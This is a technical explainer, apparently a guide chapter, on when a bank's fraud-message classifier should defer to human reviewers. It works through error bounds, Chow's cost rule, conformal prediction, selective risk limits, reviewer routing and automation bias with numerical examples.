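For 1% this gives 299 cases, and for 0.1% it gives 2,995. A handy approximation is that n cases without an error support a claim of "under 3/n". Each error the bank does find raises the number it needs:

| Errors found | Auto-decided cases needed for "under 1%" | Auto-decided cases needed for "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
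| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

Classifier B made 16 errors in 800 accepted answers, an observed rate of 2%, but the bank can claim only that the true rate is below about 3%.

These are numbers of auto-decided cases, so the cases the bank defers don't count toward them. A claim about a rare class takes many more messages. To show that the classifier misses under 1% of fraud reports, the bank needs at least 299 fraud reports and no misses. At a base rate of 2%, it would have to label about 15,000 random messages to find that many. A security team with one phishing email in 1,000 would have to label about 300,000 emails, so it will have to find phishing emails in other ways and accept that the ones it finds may not be typical.

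The calculation assumes independent cases, correct labels and a threshold that the bank chose beforehand. If the bank chooses the threshold after seeing the test results, a low error count can easily be due to luck. For example, if it tests 20 classifiers on separate samples of 299 cases, and each has a true error rate of 1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will make no errors. The bank might then pick that classifier and wrongly claim an error rate below 1%.

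The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample, so 2,995 answers without an error last month are little evidence of accuracy on a new scam.

### What a test report should contain

A report needs enough detail for someone else to judge the system and repeat the measurements after launch. The example below treats the bank's 10,000 messages from the first worked example as a fully labelled final test set, with a threshold of 90%.

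| What to report | Figures for the bank's classifier |
|---|---|
| Unit of decision; source and dates of the cases; how the bank drew and labelled them | One message; every message from one month; specialists who could not see the classifier's answers |
| Versions of the model, instructions and recalibration, and the threshold | All fixed before the test |
| Base rate | 200 fraud reports in 10,000, or 2% |
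| Answers without a valid label or score | None; any would count as deferred |
| Accuracy, share of fraud reports caught, share of flags that are right | 98.8%, 90%, 65% |
| Accuracy in each confidence group, with intervals | Flags at 90%: 90 of 100 right, interval 82–95%; the same for the other three groups |
| ECE, the bins, and the value that chance would produce | 0.0006 with one bin per group; a perfectly calibrated classifier would average about 0.001 |
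| Brier score for the chosen label | 0.007, against 0.012 if every answer had a confidence of 98.8% |
| Error-detection AUROC, overall and among flags | 0.97 overall, 0.70 among flags |
| Coverage and selective risk at the threshold, with an upper limit | 97% coverage; 15 errors in 9,700, or 0.15%; below 0.24% with 95% confidence |
| Each type of error among auto-decided cases | 10 false alarms; 5 missed fraud reports, or 2.5% of all fraud reports, with an upper limit of about 5% |
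| Selective risk at other thresholds | 0.05% at 96% coverage, 0.31% at 98.2%, 1.18% at 100% |
| The same figures by source, language and month | Separate tables, with the number of cases in each |

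## Setting the rule for deferral

A test report shows the selective risk at several thresholds, but the organisation still has to choose one. It can assign costs to errors and reviews, then defer a case whenever a review costs less than the expected cost of an error. Or it can set a limit on the error rate and automatically decide as many cases as the limit allows. The first method works only with calibrated probabilities, while the second requires labelled cases that resemble future ones.

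### The price of an error and the price of a review

Suppose any wrong answer costs a bank $500 and a review costs $10. If an answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p) × $500 on average. The bank should accept it when that is less than the cost of a review:

(1 − p) × 500 < 10

p > 1 − 10/500 = 0.98

This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most later work on the subject to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a $50 error and a $1 review give the same threshold. The review cost can also differ from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If a message needs a translator and costs $25 to review, its threshold falls to 0.95.

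So far the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, a review really costs $10 + 0.05 × $500 = $35, and the threshold becomes

p > 1 − 35/500 = 0.93

The bank should therefore accept more of the classifier's answers when its reviewers make mistakes. The 5% has to be the reviewers' error rate on deferred cases, which are probably harder than average. If they get 10% of those wrong, the threshold drops to 0.88.

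### When a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm

In practice the two mistakes rarely cost the same. In this example, a missed fraud report costs $500, a false alarm $20 and a review $10. The probability that a message reports fraud is now p.

| Action | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Clear the message as "other" | 500 × p |
| Flag it as fraud | 20 × (1 − p) |
| Send it to a reviewer | 10 |

Clearing is cheaper than a review when p is below 10/500, or 2%. Flagging is cheaper than a review when 1 − p is below 10/20, which means p is above 50%. The bank should defer everything in between. If both mistakes cost $500, the range would run from 2% to 98%. This is the symmetrical form that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives for two labels.

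A bank that pays more than $19.23 per review should never defer, because clearing or flagging the message will always have a lower expected cost. The two options have the same expected cost, $19.23, when p is 20/520, or 3.8%. At any other p, the cheaper option costs less than that.

Reviewers' mistakes mostly change the upper end of the range. If reviewers misjudge 5% of fraud reports and 5% of other messages, a review costs an expected 11 + 24p dollars, and the bank should defer when p is between 2.3% and 20%. Above 20%, the expected cost of a review, including the risk that the reviewer clears a real theft, is higher than that of a false alarm.

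The 10,000 messages from the first worked example show what the rule does. They fall into four groups, with fraud probabilities of 90%, 51%, 12% and 0.1%. The cost-based rule flags the first two groups, defers the 122 messages at 12% and clears the rest. Assuming perfect reviewers:

| Rule | Reviews | Missed fraud reports | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 20 | 98 | $11,960 |
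| Defer answers below 90% confidence | 300 | 5 | 10 | $5,700 |
| Defer when fraud is 2–50% likely | 122 | 5 | 98 | $5,680 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 |

The cost-based rule needs well under half as many reviews as the 90% threshold, for about the same total cost. Nearly all the benefit comes from reviewing the 122 messages that the classifier labels "other" with 88% confidence. Reviewing them costs $1,220, while clearing them would cost $7,500 in missed fraud.

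Flagging the 178 messages at 51% costs almost the same as having staff read them, so the choice depends on the $20 estimate for a false alarm. If a flag freezes the customer's account, $20 is probably too low. At $100 per false alarm, the upper cut-off rises to 90%, so staff should read those 178 messages as well.

### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose the classifier gives a message a 1% probability of fraud, but 5% of the messages with that score report fraud. The bank clears the message, accepting an expected loss of $5 to save a $10 review. The actual expected loss is 0.05 × $500, or $25. Over 1,000 such messages, the bank saves $10,000 in reviews and loses $25,000 on 50 missed fraud reports.

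A similar mistake near the upper cut-off costs the bank less. If a message scores 60% but the true probability is 30%, the bank flags it at an average cost of $14, when a review would have cost $10.

Researchers have long made this objection to Chow's rule. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performed badly when the probabilities were far from correct and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

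This problem is limited because the rule depends only on which side of a cut-off the probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. A message that scores 70% gets a flag whether the true figure is 60% or 95%. The bank can concentrate its labelling on messages that score close to the cut-offs of 2% and 50%. A sample of 500 messages that score about 1% should contain about five fraud reports if the score is right and about 25 if the true figure is 5%, so the error would be easy to see.

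### Prediction sets

An organisation that can't price its errors, or doesn't trust its probabilities, can use a statistical limit instead. Conformal prediction is a popular way to set one. It returns a set of labels for each text, and the set contains the right label at a rate the organisation chooses. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a bank that wants 90%:

1. The bank sets aside n labelled messages that it did not use to train the classifier.
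2. For each one, it subtracts the probability that the classifier gave the right label from 1. A high result means that the right label surprised the classifier.
3. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the one in position 0.90 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 messages, that is the 900th. Call its value q.
4. For a new message, it includes every label for which 1 minus the probability is no more than q.

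If q is 0.70, every label with a probability of at least 30% goes into the set. A message that is 95% likely to be fraud gets one label, and a message that is 60% likely to be fraud gets both. If q is 0.20, a label needs a probability of at least 80%, so the second message gets an empty set. The bank can accept the label when a message has exactly one and defer the other messages.

With the probabilities of an ordinary two-label classifier, the same 60% message gets two labels or none depending on q, so an empty set does not show that a message is new or strange. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret two labels as a sign that a case is ambiguous and an empty set as a sign that it is unlike the earlier ones, but that interpretation doesn't hold for such a classifier.

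The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration messages and the new one were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new message's result is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among the others, and it is at or below q at least 90% of the time. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor one produces more sets with both labels. The guarantee is an average over the calibration samples the bank might have drawn, so the rate for the sample it drew can be somewhat below 90%.

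A single q can fail badly for a rare class, because the common class determines its value. Suppose the bank calibrates on its 10,000 messages. More than 95% of them are ordinary messages that the classifier labels correctly with 99.9% confidence, so q is 0.001. If next month's messages are similar, about 96% of the sets will contain the right label, but no fraud report will get the label "fraud". Of 200 fraud reports, 195 will get an empty set and 5 will get "other". If the bank defers messages with empty sets, staff will still read the 195.

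Class-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian, calculates a separate q for each label from the cases that truly have that label. The 90% target then applies to fraud reports and to other messages separately. In the bank's case, any message with at least a 12% probability of fraud now gets the label "fraud", and the sets contain the right label for 195 of the 200 fraud reports. But every message gets exactly one label, so staff review nothing and the bank has 205 false alarms. If the bank raises the target to 99%, 9,900 of the 10,000 messages get both labels and go to staff. This happens because the classifier gives the last few fraud reports about the same probability of fraud as thousands of ordinary messages, so the method can't add "fraud" to the sets for those reports without adding it to the sets for the ordinary messages too.

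The bank also needs enough labelled cases of the rare class, which for a 99% target means at least 99 fraud reports. With fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, so "fraud" has to go into every set.

### What 90% set coverage means

People often take 90% set coverage to mean that 90% of the auto-decided answers are right. Suppose 1,000 cases produce these sets:

| Set | Cases | Contains the right label | Does not |
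|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| One label | 600 | 500 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

Set coverage is 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the right label. But the bank acts only on the 600 sets with a single label, and 500 of those are right, or 83%. The other 400 always count toward coverage because they contain every label. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) also links refusals to label sets, by treating a refusal to answer as a set of all possible labels.

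Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the general relation:

error rate of single labels = (1 − set coverage − share of empty sets) / share of single labels

Here the error rate among single labels is (0.10 − 0) / 0.60, or 16.7%. If 200 of the 1,000 cases got one label and the rest got both, half of the single labels could be wrong at the same 90% set coverage. Empty sets lower this error rate, because each one counts as an error in the coverage figure although nobody acts on it. With 60 empty sets, 340 double ones and 600 single ones, 6.7% of the single labels would be wrong.

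Once a bank has chosen its set coverage, it can use the formula to estimate the error rate on next month's messages before anyone labels them, by counting the empty and single sets. The estimate also assumes exchangeability, so it can't detect a change in the messages. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had used the wrong formula or had not adjusted it for the limited size of the calibration set, so a vendor's claim about single labels is worth checking.

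*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) avoids the misreading by using one threshold to select which cases to answer and then another to determine the size of the sets for those cases alone. With only two labels, though, the bank wants one answer or none, so it may as well limit selective risk directly.

### A limit on selective risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method for doing this with any classifier whose confidence score ranks its answers. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses a version that is easy to follow:

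1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, often 5% or 10%.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at any labels in the calibration sample.
3. At each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculate a binomial upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Discard every threshold whose bound exceeds the limit, and choose the one with the highest coverage from the rest. If none is left, defer everything.

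For the bank's 10,000 messages, with four candidate thresholds and a 5% chance of failure overall:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% | 5 in 9,600 | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 97% | 15 in 9,700 | 0.15% | 0.27% |
| 88% | 98.2% | 30 in 9,822 | 0.31% | 0.46% |
| 51% | 100% | 118 in 10,000 | 1.18% | 1.45% |

With a limit of 0.5%, the bank would choose the 88% threshold. With a limit of 0.4%, it would have to choose 90%, even though the observed error rate at 88% was 0.31%.

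Choosing a threshold without an upper bound on the error rate often lets through too many errors. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated systems that chose a threshold from 200 labelled cases so that the observed error rate stayed below 5%. On new cases, the error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. With an upper bound it never did, but the systems accepted less than 1% of cases on average. When the limit was 10% and errors occurred on a tenth of all cases, systems accepted 55% of cases with the exact binomial bound and 98% without a bound. Zhou and Wang worked with simulated scores, machine sounds and AI-generated images, but the arithmetic is the same for text.

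### The correction for trying many thresholds

A bank that compares many thresholds can pick one that did well only by chance, so it has to make each bound stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of failure by the number of thresholds. The table above uses this correction, allowing a 1.25% chance of failure for each of the four thresholds.

The correction increases the number of labelled cases the bank needs. To claim an error rate "under 1%" with 95% confidence, the bank needs 299 error-free answers if it tests one threshold and 528 if it tests ten. Zhou and Wang treated every one of their 200 calibration cases as a possible threshold. Allowing a 10% chance of failure, they needed 149 accepted answers without an error to support a limit of 5%. Hoeffding's bound, which is cruder, would have required 1,520, more than seven times as many cases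 as they had.

The count has to include every option the bank chose between. ShiftGuard's list contains each combination of scoring method, threshold and sample size. Checking the same bounds against a second risk limit doesn't increase the count, because the bounds don't change.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids the correction. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full chance of failure, and stops at the first that fails. In the bank's example, this reduces the bound at 88% from 0.46% to 0.41%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) instead uses a binary search and divides the chance of failure by the maximum number of thresholds the search can test, which is 14 for 10,000 cases. A fixed list or order is easier to defend, because in a binary search the labels affect which thresholds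 are tested next.

These guarantees assume that the calibration cases and new cases are independent draws from the same population, and that the bank fixed the model and scores beforehand. *Learn then Test* (2021) gives a general form of the method and uses exact binomial tests to apply it to selective classification.

A related method, conformal risk control, limits the average risk. It needs more care because, as *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains, selective risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. If many of the classifier's most confident answers are wrong, a stricter threshold can raise the error rate. The paper therefore adds a condition on how much the chosen threshold can move when the calibration data change slightly.

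### How much a limit forces a bank to defer

No threshold can remove errors without deferring at least some cases. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the limit is α, Kotte shows that the share it defers must be at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A classifier that is wrong on 10% of cases has to defer at least 8.2% of them to keep its error rate below 2% on the rest. That minimum assumes its confidence score ranks every error below every correct answer. Real scores are less accurate, so more cases have to be deferred. Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025), in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, classified virus particles used in gene therapy and reduced the error rate among auto-decided cases from 16.8% to 6.9%. The same calculation gives a minimum deferral of about 11% for that reduction, and they deferred 34.5%. Their test had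 only 310 cases, so these figures are rough.

A bank should calculate this minimum before it spends money on calibration. Kotte tested six LLMs on eight datasets, including exam questions and the extraction of names from text. At the stricter limits, even the most successful method could guarantee the limit in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. Many of the models were wrong too often. They were wrong on 42% of the exam questions on average, so a 10% limit would have meant deferring at least 36% of those questions.

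Error limits can hold for LLM judgements under the right conditions. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an LLM judged answers, sent the uncertain ones to a second evaluation method, and abstained if it was still unsure. The observed error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in every configuration, and the second method allowed more verdicts than abstaining immediately. This approach needs the model's internal scores, so it won't work with a vendor that returns only text.

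### When new cases differ from the old ones

An upper bound accounts for chance variation in the sample but doesn't protect against a change in the cases. Zhou and Wang showed this by simulating six groups of cases with different error rates. When they mixed all six into both the calibration and test data, the exact binomial method exceeded its limit in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 11% to 30% of trials, above the 10% they had allowed.

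The hardest groups caused most of the failures. In the test on AI-generated images, the 20% limit held whenever the new data included at most one of the three hardest image generators, and failed every time the data included all three. A bank that calibrates on last year's scams could likewise exceed its limit when it meets several new, convincing ones.

Zhou and Wang tried calculating a threshold for each known group and using the strictest. In the simulation, this reduced the failures to between 0% and 7%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2% when the limit was 10%. The method also gives no guarantee for a group absent from calibration.

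Kotte's results for LLMs were worse. When he calibrated on one dataset and used the threshold on another where the model's error rate was above the limit, selective risk exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome failed in the same 14 cases, at all seven speeds of adjustment he tried, but it reduced violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. A monitor that received the right answer for every case, including deferred ones, detected the problem better and approved none of the 16 transfers between datasets. Most banks don't learn the right answer for every message, so they would have to label a random sample regularly.

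### A benchmark that combines sets and costs

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, a 2026 benchmark by Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, tests prediction sets and deferral costs together. It covers 15 public datasets, including credit-card defaults in Taiwan, European card payments, hospital readmissions and heavy-truck failures. The researchers trained seven kinds of conventional model with Platt scaling, isotonic regression or no recalibration, and repeated each combination on ten random splits, for a total of 3,150 runs. They set the target coverage of the prediction sets at 90%, the cost of missing a rare case at 10 and the cost of a false alarm at 1, and varied the cost of a review.

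| Rule | Rare cases with the right label in the set | Deferred | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold without deferral | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 |
| Conformal prediction with a single q | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 |
| Class-conditional conformal prediction | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 |
| The same with cost control | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 |

The set-coverage results are convincing and match what the theory predicts. Using a single q gave poor set coverage for the rare class on many datasets, including 0.8% for truck failures under one type of model. Class-conditional sets brought the average back above 90%. But a set with both labels always contains the right one, so the 97.7% in the last row is due in large part to deferring nearly three-quarters of the cases.

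The cost results are much weaker. The averages in the table seem to leave out the price of reviews. If each review cost 0.5, deferring 71.9% of cases would add 0.36 per case, bringing the total to 0.38, which is higher than the 0.34 for a threshold without deferral. Class-conditional sets without cost control would cost 0.33, only slightly less than the threshold. Elsewhere the paper reports an average cost of 0.313 for the cost-controlled rule at this review price, 38.6% below the cost-based threshold. That comparison puts the cost-based threshold at 0.510, but the table gives 0.340 for the same rule, which uses no reviews.

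Singh and colleagues also report that reviews are worthwhile at a cost of up to 4.35 each when a missed case costs 50. That can't be right if a false alarm costs 1, because flagging the doubtful cases without review would never cost more than 1 each. The high break-even cost suggests that the comparison used a badly placed threshold. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about whether isotonic regression reduces deferral for one family of models. The benchmark is good evidence for calculating q separately for each class, but not for any particular saving.

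The study also used no text or language models; each case was a row of numbers or categories. Some datasets do have base rates close to the 2% in the bank's example, and the failure of a single q depends on scores and base rates, so it should also occur with text. The deferral rates probably won't carry over, because customers and scammers change their wording, LLM scores often take only a few values, and the researchers used the same 10-to-1 cost ratio for truck failures as for credit. They list unstructured data such as clinical notes as a limitation, and warn that a q based on fewer than 50 rare cases is unstable.

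### Choosing between costs and limits

In theory, the two approaches lead to the same kind of rule. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that accepting cases whose expected loss is below some cut-off is optimal whether the goal is to minimise total cost, maximise coverage under a risk limit, or minimise risk at a required coverage. When many cases fall exactly at the cut-off, the optimal rule may accept some of them at random, which a bank might find hard to explain to a customer.

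The proof measures risk as the average cost of errors, but most limits in practice only count errors, and the difference can be expensive. With an error limit of 0.5% on its 10,000 messages, the bank gets the highest coverage by accepting every answer with at least 88% confidence. This meets the limit, but the bank reviews the wrong messages. It checks the 178 doubtful fraud flags and clears, without review, the 122 messages in which 15 customers report fraud. The total cost is $11,980, which is slightly more than accepting every answer without review and more than twice the cost of the cost-based rule.

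Using costs to set the deferral threshold works well for decisions that a bank makes often and can price, such as routing fraud messages, provided that it has calibrated scores and keeps checking them. It also lets the bank lower the threshold when a mistake would cost more. If a missed report would cost $5,000 instead of $500, the bank should defer once the probability of fraud reaches 0.2% rather than 2%.

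A limit is better when people can't agree on a price. Franc and colleagues give the example of errors and reviews whose costs are measured in different units. A law firm could price an hour of a reviewer's time but would struggle to price the release of a privileged document, and its client may prefer a limit on how often that happens. A limit also works with scores that rank errors well but are badly calibrated. *MOBA* (2019) describes an intermediate approach for cases where the number of reviewers is the constraint. It fixes the share of cases to defer and needs only the costs of the two kinds of mistake, not the cost of a review.

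A bank can also use both, deriving the cut-offs of 2% and 50% from its costs and then testing them on fresh labelled messages with a separate limit for missed fraud. It does not need to correct for multiple thresholds, because it sets the cut-offs from its costs before anyone looks at the test labels. If 5 of 9,600 cleared messages in the new test again turned out to report fraud, the bank could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.11% of the messages it clears report fraud.

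## Sending cases to reviewers and monitoring the system

A deferral rule only puts a case in a reviewer's queue. In the earlier example, a customer reports an unrecognised payment and mentions a son who sometimes uses the card. Suppose the bank's classifier labels the message "fraud report" with 51% confidence, which is too low for the bank to act on. The message should go to someone who handles both fraud and disputes, because either label could be right. That person needs to see the message, the customer's recent payments and the written definition of each label. The review also needs a deadline, since 23 minutes was too long in the Revolut theft. If nobody meets the deadline, the bank should take a safe temporary step, such as blocking payments to new recipients.

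Along with the usual scores, thresholds and decisions, the bank should log the reviewer's reason, when the message entered the queue, when the reviewer opened and closed it, and what the screen showed. Without these details, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer considered the message carefully or just clicked through it.

### When a review helps

Deferral reduces errors only if reviewers do better than the classifier on the deferred cases, which are harder than most. In the worked example, the 90% threshold sends 300 messages to the fraud desk. The classifier is wrong on 88 of the 178 it flagged and on 15 of the 122 it labelled "other". If the specialists get 95% of all messages right but only 80% of the deferred ones, they would make about 36 mistakes on the flagged messages, compared with the classifier's 88, and about 24 on those labelled "other", compared with its 15.

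Those extra mistakes mostly do little harm, though. If specialists misjudge a fifth of the 122 messages, fraud reports and others alike, they miss 3 fraud reports, while the classifier misses 15. A bank that looked only at the number of errors would cancel these reviews and leave 12 more defrauded customers waiting. It should compare the harm caused by each kind of error. It should also measure reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases by having senior staff relabel a sample without seeing the earlier answers.

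An early study of this problem, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), trained one model to predict human error and another to predict the algorithm's error, then used the difference between the two predictions to choose which cases to send to people. This worked better than sending people the cases on which the algorithm was least certain, though that simpler rule still beat leaving every case to the algorithm or every case to people.

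How much review a system needs is also hard to guess from its accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to meet the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

### Six hundred deferred cases and time for four hundred

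Suppose the rule defers 600 messages in a month and the fraud desk can read 400. A missed fraud report still costs $500 and a false alarm $20. The 600 messages fall into three groups of 200, and reviewers are always right:

| Probability of fraud | Cost of clearing a message unread | Cost of flagging it unread | Benefit of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $200 | $12 | $12 |
| 10% | $50 | $18 | $18 |
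| 3% | $15 | $19.40 | $15 |

Reviewing a message saves the bank the cost of the cheaper automatic action, so that cost is the benefit of the review. If the desk ranks messages by the chance that the label "other" is wrong, it reads the 40% and 10% groups and clears the 3% group, at a cost of $3,000. If it ranks them by benefit instead, it reads the 10% and 3% groups and flags the 40% group, at a cost of $2,400.

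How the bank handles the unread messages matters much more than the order. If it accepts the more probable label for the unread 40% group, it clears all 200 messages, misses 80 fraud reports and loses $40,000. Every deferral rule therefore needs a written fallback for cases that nobody reviews.

The two rankings sometimes agree. If a false alarm costs $100 because it freezes the account, the benefits become $60, $50 and $15, and both rankings pick the same 400 messages. Reviewers' mistakes also reduce the benefit of a review. With the original costs and a 5% error rate on both kinds of message, reviewing a message in the 40% group is worth $1.40 but costs $10. If some reviews take longer than others, the desk should divide each benefit by the minutes that review takes.

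In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared similar rankings on a benchmark they built from financial questions and scientific claims. The benchmark has 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and each ranking was used to select 144 for review. One ranking used only the estimated risk of error. The other, review value, multiplied that risk by how easily a reviewer could correct the error and by how serious the error was. Nearly all the answers selected under either ranking were wrong, but the available evidence could correct about 43 of those selected by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value.

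The result depends heavily on how Park and colleagues built the test. They set by hand how easy each type of error was to correct, and their rules for counting an answer as correctable closely followed the same types. When they raised the hand-set values by 0.2, the review-value ranking lost its advantage. That ranking also left more of the serious errors unread, including every claim that overstated its scope. The benchmark supports considering what a review will achieve when choosing cases, but it used no human reviewers and doesn't measure how much money a bank would save this way.

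Ranking won't fix a permanent shortage of reviewers either. If 600 messages arrive every month and reviewers read 400, 1,200 will be waiting after six months, which is three months' work. The bank has to hire more reviewers, improve the classifier or openly accept a higher error rate.

### Thresholds that move with the queue

Reviewer shortages often come and go, which is a reason to let the threshold vary. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time because they ignore changes in staffing and the number of posts. Their method sends a post to a reviewer if the expected harm of leaving it unread outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause. They estimate this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. They showed that the method does better than ones that ignore the queue, but only in theory and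 simulation, and they assumed that reviewers always recognise harmful posts.

*To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to LLM answers. It sets a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round a case waits. If experts answered immediately, the system should send them every case where its own answer is less than 75% likely to be right. When experts finish a case in only 35% of rounds, the paper's formula puts this threshold at 69% or lower, and it falls further as the queue grows.

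They tested this on mathematics and medical questions, using the agreement among 20 generated answers as the confidence score. These tests were also simulations, and they assumed that the experts never made mistakes. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 68% of the time. A rule that treated the scores as true probabilities had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best version of their method. Excess cost here is the cost beyond that of a policy given the true accuracy at each score. Calibrated scores are as necessary for a moving threshold as for a fixed one.

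A fraud desk that adopts a moving threshold should set a floor for it. Otherwise, when a wave of fraud fills the review queue, the system would clear more doubtful messages without human review.

### Learning which reviewer to ask

So far all reviewers have been interchangeable. Learning to defer trains the routing rule on the reviewers' own record, so that a case goes to whoever is most likely to get it right:

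probability that the classifier is right on this case, compared with

probability that reviewer j is right on this case, for every reviewer j

If reviewers have no workload limits, each case can go to the reviewer most likely to decide it correctly. When workloads are limited, choosing the best reviewer for one case can reduce the expected number of correct decisions overall. Suppose Ana would be right on a phishing report with probability 95% and on a card dispute with probability 90%, while Ben would be right on the phishing report with probability 90% and on the dispute with probability 60%, and each has time for one case. Sending the phishing report to Ana and the dispute to Ben gives 1.55 expected correct decisions, while swapping them gives 1.80.

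Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that assigns fraud alerts to analysts. It trains a classifier on past alerts and a second model that predicts, from the alert and the analyst's identity, whether that analyst will be right. Training gives more weight to costlier mistakes. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once to get as many right as possible within each analyst's workload limit. The second model needs only one analyst's answer per past alert, which is what most fraud desks have.

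The test used a public dataset of one million artificial bank-account applications, recorded as tables of customer attributes rather than text. Of these, 1.1% were fraudulent. The nine analysts were also artificial, and their errors followed a formula based on the application and the alert score. Counting a missed fraud as 1, the misclassification cost per 100 alerts in one typical scenario was 3.40 with the new method, 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 with the classifier alone. The new method was significantly better than the earlier one in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it was indistinguishable from random assignment.

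Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%, which roughly matches the gap to the earlier method. Their results imply a saving of about 13% over random assignment, a simpler system that a bank might be using. In the two scenarios where false alarms cost the least, the model ranked the analysts' right and wrong answers worse than chance would, so the gain in one of them probably came from choosing which alerts to leave to the classifier. The analysts were simulated with a formula, which doesn't capture how real analysts get tired, change their habits and copy each other. For text, a bank would replace the table with the message or a numerical representation of it, and the saving may differ.

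Training data can be expensive to collect because many methods need every expert's answer on every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one expert per case, and reports the same accuracy with under 40% of the usual queries. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses both the expert and what extra information to obtain for them, since a payment history might help a new analyst but not an experienced one. The evidence in both papers comes from theory and benchmark tests.

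Always sending the hardest cases to the best analyst can be unfair to her, because her error rate will look worse than her colleagues'. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which makes comparisons fair and provides fresh training data.

### What to show the reviewer

The bank has to decide whether the reviewer should see "fraud report, 51%" before answering. Seeing it can cause automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two mistakes that result from this bias, following wrong advice and missing problems that the system didn't flag.

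Experiments disagree about how serious the bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The four that found no bias all used experts doing work like their own, and the three studies that found bias among experts on realistic tasks found much less of it. This is mildly reassuring for fraud specialists, but a reviewer with 400 messages to clear has a reason to hurry, which may make them more prone to the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

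Scores and explanations often fail to help reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study by Green and Chen (2019) that gave people pretrial case files with and without a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate. In a parole experiment with 48 participants, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that people agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The measure counted agreement with both right and wrong advice, so lower agreement isn't necessarily better. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. In a payment dispute, a link to the payment makes the answer easier to check than a paragraph of the model's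 reasoning does.

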